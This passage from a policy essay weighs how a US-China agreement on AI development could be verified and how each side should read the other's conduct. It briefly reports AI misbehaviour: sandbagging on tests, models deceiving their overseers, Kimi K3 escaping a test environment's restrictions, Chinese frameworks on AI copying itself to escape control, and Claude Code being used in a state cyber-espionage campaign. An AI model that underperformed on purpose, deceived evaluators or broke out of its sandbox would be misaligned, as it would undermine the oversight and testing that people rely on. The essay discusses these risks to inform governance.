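3. The neutral centre confirms that they match the codes, so the owner cannot substitute something harmless.
4. It runs the other country's tests and releases only the results.

The codes could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network connecting the chips. Using the chips themselves is quicker, but Beijing would have to trust that an American-designed chip contained no hidden functions, and Washington would have to trust the same of a Huawei chip. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

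Network devices can be simpler, so the two countries could inspect them or even make them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install external verification hardware within several months. They are less sure how long the network version would take at scale. They judge that nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

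Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they warn that a state could probably get around both chip-based and external checks until the research advances. According to *AI Verification* (Harack 2026), tools that could make agreements credible without exposing secrets were still new in April 2026. The United States should not count on such tools to protect it in the next year or two.

Checks that rely on people could start sooner. Governments could reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff and use their intelligence services. A large project needs many workers, any of whom might talk, but the results depend on how loyal they are and how well they lie. An American engineer who reported a violation would probably face less danger than a Chinese one, which is a version of Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that an agreement would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones.

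Harack and colleagues consider one arrangement already verifiable, a shared project in which countries pool their resources. Each country can see the work from inside. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would have this advantage.

These reviews mostly assess what determined governments could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes strong political support for cooperation. In the autumn of 2026, Washington and Beijing were still discussing incident reports and an exchange of testing methods, neither of which would involve inspecting each other's computers.

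### Algorithms and alignment

A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from fewer chips. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a project that needs the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 1,200 in four. Inspectors might not be able to find a site that small.

An agreement could limit research as well as computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes and ranks 28 possible ways to check compliance with such limits. Some would be used to look for secret projects, and others to monitor organisations doing declared high-risk work, check how they use their chips or slow the spread of dangerous research. The ranking is based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, so it is more useful for choosing what to study than for predicting what would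 work.

Research is hard to check because a small team can make an important discovery and carry it away in its members' heads. A government can show inspectors what one team is doing, but proving that no other team exists is much harder. Inspections would also expose valuable secrets, because an inspector who understood a new training method well enough to judge whether it broke the rules could explain it to engineers at home. Governments that accepted a count of their chips might still refuse inspections of their research.

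Nobody can yet verify that a powerful model is aligned. The neutral data centre could prove that a company had run a required test on the right model and reported the true score, but a good score doesn't prove that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that existing tests of AI risks are limited, and that showing a model follows a technical rule doesn't show that the rule prevents harm. Harack and colleagues count *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems.

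More thorough tests might need access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copied those weights could run the model. Even if the United States and China protected the weights well and followed every rule, they could still build a system that deceived them both. In the earlier formulas, verification can greatly reduce the loss from a miss (*M*) but does much less to reduce the risk that remains when both countries hold back (*q*₀).

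Agreements on the pace or scale of development are easier to check than agreements to build only safe AI. They help more with misalignment if they last long enough for researchers to find better tests for it.

### Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

An agreement could instead ban military AI and leave civilian AI alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods could guide checks on AI. But nuclear inspectors can look for material suitable for a bomb, while a general-purpose AI model contains nothing comparable that marks it as military.

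In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses *dual-use distinguishability* to mean how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Kot argues that this depends on a country's economy as well as the technology. Outsiders find it harder to tell the uses apart when the government can pressure private companies to serve its aims, and when civilian and military industries work closely together. Both conditions apply to China, where Xi Jinping has brought the two industries closer.

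From the 1990s the United States tried to approve exports to China for civilian use and block those that would directly help the Chinese military. Kot traces how officials came to think they could no longer separate the two. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country, pointing out that the Chinese military used supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

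Kot's history helps explain how a policy aimed at China's military could look to Beijing like an attack on its whole economy. But it covers only one country, and close ties between companies and the army do not show whether the army wants to defend China or expand it.

A ban on particular military uses of AI would be hard to enforce even if both countries wanted it. Inspectors would have to examine weapons and classified systems, and many narrow military tools need little computing power. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort. A rule covering all very large training runs would be easier to check because inspectors would not need to decide what a model was for.

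Better checks on how customers use exported chips could also help with the problem Kot describes. Baker and colleagues suggest that these checks might replace some country-wide bans. If China were a security seeker, its companies could then buy chips for civilian work, and American precautions would do less damage. If China were greedy, the United States would have to detect misuse before it mattered, so the timing problem would remain.

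### When knowing more makes a race worse

Monitoring whether a rival is keeping an agreement can also reveal how far the rival has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, closely matched teams could skimp on safety if they knew each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) extends the model to races in which luck can also decide the winner.

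They find that the effect of openness depends on decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. When luck matters a lot, the race is safer if both states know each other's abilities than if each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. Openness can be more dangerous when a small lead is likely to settle the race and losing would be very harmful. With one set of illustrative values, openness stops being safer when decisiveness reaches about 6, on a scale where 0 means pure chance.

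The missile gap of the late 1950s shows the danger of too little information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Reliable inspections might have spared both countries part of that race, whatever Soviet leaders intended.

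Sputnik had a different effect. President Eisenhower had not given the American satellite programme high priority, but after the Soviet launch in October 1957 his government hurried to catch up and launched its own satellite less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of how proof that a rival is close can intensify competition. These cases help illustrate their model but are weaker as tests of it, since many other things affected both programmes.

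Present AI competition has some features of the more dangerous case, since the two countries are close in the race and a fast takeoff could make a small lead decisive. Monitoring that published each country's latest test scores might therefore encourage both to take more risks. The neutral data centre could avoid this by reporting only whether a model had met the agreed rules.

The warning drawn from the model applies less directly to an agreement that both countries are keeping. Emery-Xu and colleagues study states that are already racing. They acknowledge that information can play a different role when states can make agreements, because each can then make its restraint conditional on the other's behaviour. Even so, inspectors should learn as little as possible about how well a rival's models work.

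### The cost of a false accusation

Monitoring can wrongly indicate that a state is breaking its promises. If the United States then abandons restraint, it starts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and the error does as much harm as any other false alarm. The table shows the trust threshold when this risk is added to the *C* = 1 example.

| Chance of catching a real violation in time | No false accusations | 10% chance of a false accusation | 30% | 50% |
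|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

More sensitive monitoring is not always better. If the United States raised its chance of catching a violation from 70% to 90%, but the chance of a false accusation rose from 10% to 50%, the threshold would rise from 0.39 to 0.41. These percentages apply to the whole life of an agreement, over which small errors add up. If each quarterly check has a 5% chance of producing a false accusation, the chance of at least one in three years is 46%.

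Accusations also deserve more doubt when the other side was already likely to comply. Suppose monitoring catches 70% of violators and wrongly accuses 10% of compliant states. If Washington starts out 60% sure that China is complying, about 18% of accusations will be false. If it starts out 90% sure, more than half will be.

Many of the proposed checks use samples and estimates, and Baker and colleagues warn that these may not distinguish a small violation from random error. An agreement could allow for this by ignoring differences too small to matter, so that officials react only to projects large enough to be a threat.

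Refusing an inspection is also ambiguous evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials could treat a refusal as a sign of a serious violation, as they can in nuclear inspections, because a cheating state could otherwise simply keep inspectors out. But Harack and colleagues cite research which found that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services to foreign enemies. A Chinese government that feared American sabotage could have a similar reason to close a data centre to inspectors. Checks that reveal fewer secrets would make that excuse less believable and a refusal better evidence of cheating.

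The safest first response to a warning is usually to check again by a different method. If power readings look wrong, inspectors can examine network records or interview staff before anyone restarts a training run. But a secret project could advance during each extra check. Officials have time for a two-month check if the project needs a year to become dangerous, whereas if it needs only three months, they may have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

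## What China's conduct reveals about its aims

Washington has to decide whether to seek an agreement with China before inspectors can check whether China keeps it, so American officials have to judge China by what its government and companies say and do. Most of that behaviour would make sense for either a security seeker or a greedy state, so it should change officials' estimates of which one China is only a little.

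### How far one act should move an estimate

Suppose an official starts with a probability of 0.5 that China is a security seeker, or odds of 1 to 1. If China then does something that a security seeker is twice as likely to do as a greedy state, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.67. If China instead makes a statement that a security seeker is only 1.1 times as likely to make as a greedy state, the probability rises to 0.52. A more suspicious official who started at 0.2 would move to 0.33 after the act, or to 0.22 after the statement.

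To get from 0.5 to the original trust threshold of 0.70, the official would need evidence about 2.3 times as likely from a security seeker. Ten mildly reassuring statements, each 1.1 times as likely, would be enough if they were independent. But ten speeches that repeat the same official line may provide little more evidence than one.

Inaction is also evidence of China's aims. If 40% of security seekers and 20% of greedy states would accept a certain inspection, China's refusal lowers the estimated probability that it is a security seeker from 0.5 to 0.43.

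Statements are weak evidence of a state's aims because a greedy state also wants others to trust it. In Kydd's theory, a gesture is informative when a greedy state would lose more by making it than it would gain from being trusted. Suppose being trusted is worth 0.3 to a security seeker and 0.5 to a greedy state, which hopes to exploit the trust later. If the security seeker would lose 0.2 by making a gesture and the greedy state would lose 0.6, only the security seeker will make it. If the greedy state would lose only 0.4, both will make it, and Washington won't be able to tell which kind of state it faces.

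A greedy China that needed powerful AI to coerce its neighbours would give up a lot by accepting a verifiable limit on its own largest training runs. While it was behind, it would give up much less by calling on every country to stop.

Gestures large enough to reassure a rival are also risky, because a greedy rival can exploit them. In models like Kydd's, if two security seekers distrust each other deeply enough, neither makes such a gesture first. The lack of such gestures between Washington and Beijing is therefore only weak evidence that either of them is greedy.

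A change in domestic policy can be a safer first step, since a rival has less opportunity to exploit it. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate. Western governments began to trust him more because they thought a leader who wanted those reforms was less likely to want expansion abroad. A domestic policy that they didn't connect to foreign aims would not have reassured them.

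Glaser warns that a government that overlooks its rival's fear will mistake defensive acts for greed. When President Obama moved more American forces to East Asia, Beijing saw the move as hostile because it thought the forces already there were enough for their stated purpose. Washington could misread China in the same way. Suppose a greedy state has an 80% chance of expanding its AI programme, a frightened security seeker has a 60% chance, and a security seeker that feels safe has a 20% chance. If China expands its programme, an official who recognises its fear should lower the estimated probability that China is a security seeker from 50% to 43%. An official who thinks China has nothing to fear would lower it to 20%.

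Taiwan makes it harder to tell which type China is. Glaser notes that Chinese officials regard unification as a matter of national security, while the United States rejects the use of force to achieve it. Preparations for an invasion are strong evidence that China would fight for Taiwan, but weaker evidence that it would use superintelligence to dominate the rest of the world.

### Motive and belief about misalignment

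Whether a government will race depends on what it wants and on whether it thinks it could lose control of its AI. The percentages in the table are illustrative chances that China would hold back if the United States did.

| China's type | Fears loss of control | Dismisses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | Prefers shared restraint if it trusts the United States (90%) | May race for prosperity or protection (40%) |
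| Greedy state | May avoid the most dangerous systems and seek power in other ways (50%) | Races for power (5%) |

If all four combinations are equally likely, there is a 46% chance that China would respond to American restraint with restraint of its own. Evidence that raised the probability that China is a security seeker from 0.5 to 0.67 would increase that chance to about 53%, and evidence that raised the probability that China fears loss of control by the same amount would increase it to 54%. Officials should compare this overall chance with the trust threshold, so they need to know what Chinese leaders believe about AI as well as what they want.

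If China held back, the probability that it was a security seeker would rise to 0.70, and the probability that it feared loss of control would rise to 0.76. Restraint would therefore be slightly better evidence of fear than of peaceful aims. The difference matters because a greedy China that had stopped only out of fear might resume once its engineers claimed to have solved alignment.

### What Beijing believes about the danger

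Chinese officials have discussed loss of control for at least two years. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a September 2024 safety framework, overseen by the country's internet regulator, that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A new version a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the framework's new principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

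Xi has used similar language. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control," according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that in November he told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Three days before that meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

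A greedy government would lose almost nothing by issuing these warnings, so they are weak evidence of China's motives but better evidence of what its officials believe. The frameworks were guidance for Chinese developers, and Beijing would have had little reason to warn its own companies about a danger it thought imaginary. The *Qiushi* article is harder to judge because its timing suggests that it may also have been meant for Americans.

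Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to Chinese intelligence, has written an article about AI risk in terms that both countries share. Shared terms would help the two governments use their planned incident channel, whatever China's aims. One researcher's article is also weak evidence of official policy. The institute's president, Fu Xiaoqiang, emphasized different concerns in an article for a party newspaper in November. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he accused unnamed countries of using technological superiority to contain rivals. He wanted China to depend less on foreign technology, stockpile strategic materials and prepare for the worst.

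Beijing has other fears about AI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). He also saw advanced American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure, CNA reports. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. These fears don't necessarily favour restraint, because a government worried about American cyberattacks may want better models of its own as soon as possible.

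Even officials who worry about losing control of AI may not think that racing makes it more likely. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports that he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Someone with this view could fund safety research heavily and still see no reason to slow down.

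### Rules that bind Chinese companies

Regulation delays companies and costs them money, so it is stronger evidence of what China's government believes than speeches are. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. In May 2026 the government issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. According to CNA, China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

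Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned on September 1 about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Chinese models have shown part of this behaviour. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are weak evidence about its foreign aims, and they delayed the release of models without limiting how powerful the models could be. Supporters of restraint can point to China's AI rules as evidence that Beijing is willing to put safety ahead of speed, and the 2023 delays are the best example because they came when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. But Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success had made Beijing worry about ideological control as well as falling behind. Beijing regulated generative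 AI to preserve stability at home while continuing to develop its own. A greedy one-party state would have the same reason to control what chatbots say.

The agent rules are better evidence of concern about misalignment, since political censorship does not require developers to be able to stop a runaway agent. But a government that cared only about reliability and cybersecurity might also have written them. Rules that made companies stop training until they had solved a safety problem would show much more concern about loss of control.

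The rules are also relevant to Dodge and Hochberg's argument that Chinese companies would, with the party's help, ignore an international agreement. The 2023 delays show that Beijing can make its companies wait when it wants to, but not that it would do so to keep a promise to the United States.

### Companies aiming at superintelligence

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, has a stated roadmap to superintelligence. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes Alibaba's embrace of this goal as a challenge to the common belief that China wants AI only for practical uses. Other Chinese companies have similar ambitions. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea."

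People who fear a miss can reasonably conclude from Alibaba's roadmap that Chinese developers would not stop at human-level AI if they could go further. People who fear a false alarm can answer that talk of superintelligence attracts customers and investors, as it does in the United States. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If that is right, the roadmap may overstate what Alibaba expects to build.

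The government's aims are broader. It wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, interprets this goal as including widespread use of AI for economic and geopolitical benefit, as well as having the best models. Since early 2026 the government has pushed to put AI into every industry. Both a security seeker and a greedy state would want the resulting economic growth, but a greedy state would also want the power that came with it.

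Beijing could probably stop Alibaba from pursuing superintelligence but hasn't, which is a reason to doubt that Chinese leaders think superintelligence is both close and uncontrollable. Letting Alibaba continue is weak evidence of greed, because Washington also lets its companies pursue superintelligence. A secret government project that took over the companies' best chips and researchers would be more alarming. But a security seeker might start one too, if it expected an American project to leave it defenceless.

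Whatever Beijing's motives, Chinese companies' roadmaps to superintelligence could affect how much harm the United States would suffer if it failed to recognize a greedy China. The closer those companies are to superintelligence, the less time a greedy Chinese government would need to take over their work and exploit American restraint.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown

On September 14, 2026, China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slower pace by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." A *China Daily* editorial the same day described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

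A greedy China would refuse to slow down because it wanted to win. A security seeker would also have good reason to refuse this proposal, since Amodei wanted to restrict China's chips and keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, so the refusal is weak evidence of greed. It does suggest that Chinese leaders do not yet think the danger is great enough to accept permanent second place. An offer of equal restraint would be a better test, but Trump opposes a slowdown and has not made such an offer.

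The public refusal also slightly weakens the argument that China wants others to slow down so that it can catch up. On the same day, Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China," CBS News reported. A government that hoped to exploit an American pause might have welcomed the proposal, or at least kept quiet. The evidence is limited, however, because Beijing may have been privately pleased, or may have cared more about the chip restrictions than about the pause.

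*Global Times* argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This could be a sincere concern, a convenient argument against export controls, or both.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported in August that eight more countries had since joined, though WAICO had yet to settle its leadership.

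Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's launch, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

Dodge and Hochberg think WAICO would rival the American and British AI safety institutes and let Beijing write the rules and spread technology to itself and its allies. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. China, however, says the UN should play the central role, and WAICO's founding agreement promises to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

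A security seeker worried about American dominance would want an organisation like WAICO for partners and a say in the rules, and a greedy state would want it for influence over other members. Hosting WAICO and training foreign engineers cost little relative to the size of China's AI industry, and the aims Xinhua lists do not limit any member's AI development. WAICO would become a costly signal if it gave foreign inspectors access to China's largest data centres.

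Dodge and Hochberg contrast the proposal with a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed a few months later. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to do 80% to 90% of the work of attacking about thirty targets, and broke into about four. The campaign is good evidence that China will use AI against other countries while calling for cooperation. But states that only want security also spy on rivals, so it is much weaker evidence that China wants to expand.

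All this evidence combined may matter less than any single piece of it appears to. Suppose the company roadmaps, the rejection of a slowdown and WAICO are each 0.9 times as likely from a security seeker as from a greedy state, while the warnings and the domestic rules are each 1.1 times as likely. Together they would lower the probability that China is a security seeker from 0.5 to only 0.47. These ratios are guesses, but anyone who thinks the record is decisive has to explain why a Chinese government of the other type would have behaved very differently.

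### How American conduct looks from Beijing

Beijing faces the same problem in judging the United States. Washington may restrict chip exports because it fears what China would do with the chips, or because it wants to dominate China. Chinese officials tend to assume the second motive. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that Beijing describes the controls as an American attempt to keep technological hegemony by breaking up supply chains.

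American officials have given Beijing some reason to think so. The week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. If it does so out of fear, Washington could still see the response as new evidence of greed.

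A company's product can also start a spiral, even if the company isn't acting for its government. Zeng describes how ChatGPT's success made Beijing anxious about the United States, and how DeepSeek's success later made Washington anxious about China.

American politicians can talk about a race with China without committing to anything, and much of this talk is for an American audience. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI regulations into law would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. A sensible Chinese official would discount such remarks as evidence of American aims, just as American officials should discount Xi's speeches about cooperation.

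The remarks are more informative about belief. Trump dismisses the danger, so even a Chinese official who was certain that the United States was a security seeker could doubt that it would hold back. Under the illustrative percentages in the table of types, the chance of American restraint would be 40% if American leaders dismissed the danger and 90% if they feared it. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the American government thinks AI is risky but is mainly concerned about competition when it thinks about China. If Chinese officials share her view, the chance would lie between those figures.

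The safety pledges of American companies are unlikely to reassure Beijing much. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. But the pledges came from companies rather than the government, and companies can abandon a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive. Amodei's plan would also preserve the American lead, and even a United States that wanted to dominate China could accept a slowdown that left China further behind.

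A company's pledge would be more convincing if outsiders could verify it and the company kept it while Chinese rivals caught up. A law limiting American companies would also be more convincing, because it would be harder to abandon. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that relations would be fine while both were in power, CNA reported, but neither can bind his successor. Two weeks earlier, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Some of them had already pressed Johnson to pass AI safeguards, so Beijing may soon learn whether Congress is willing to impose limits that the president rejects.
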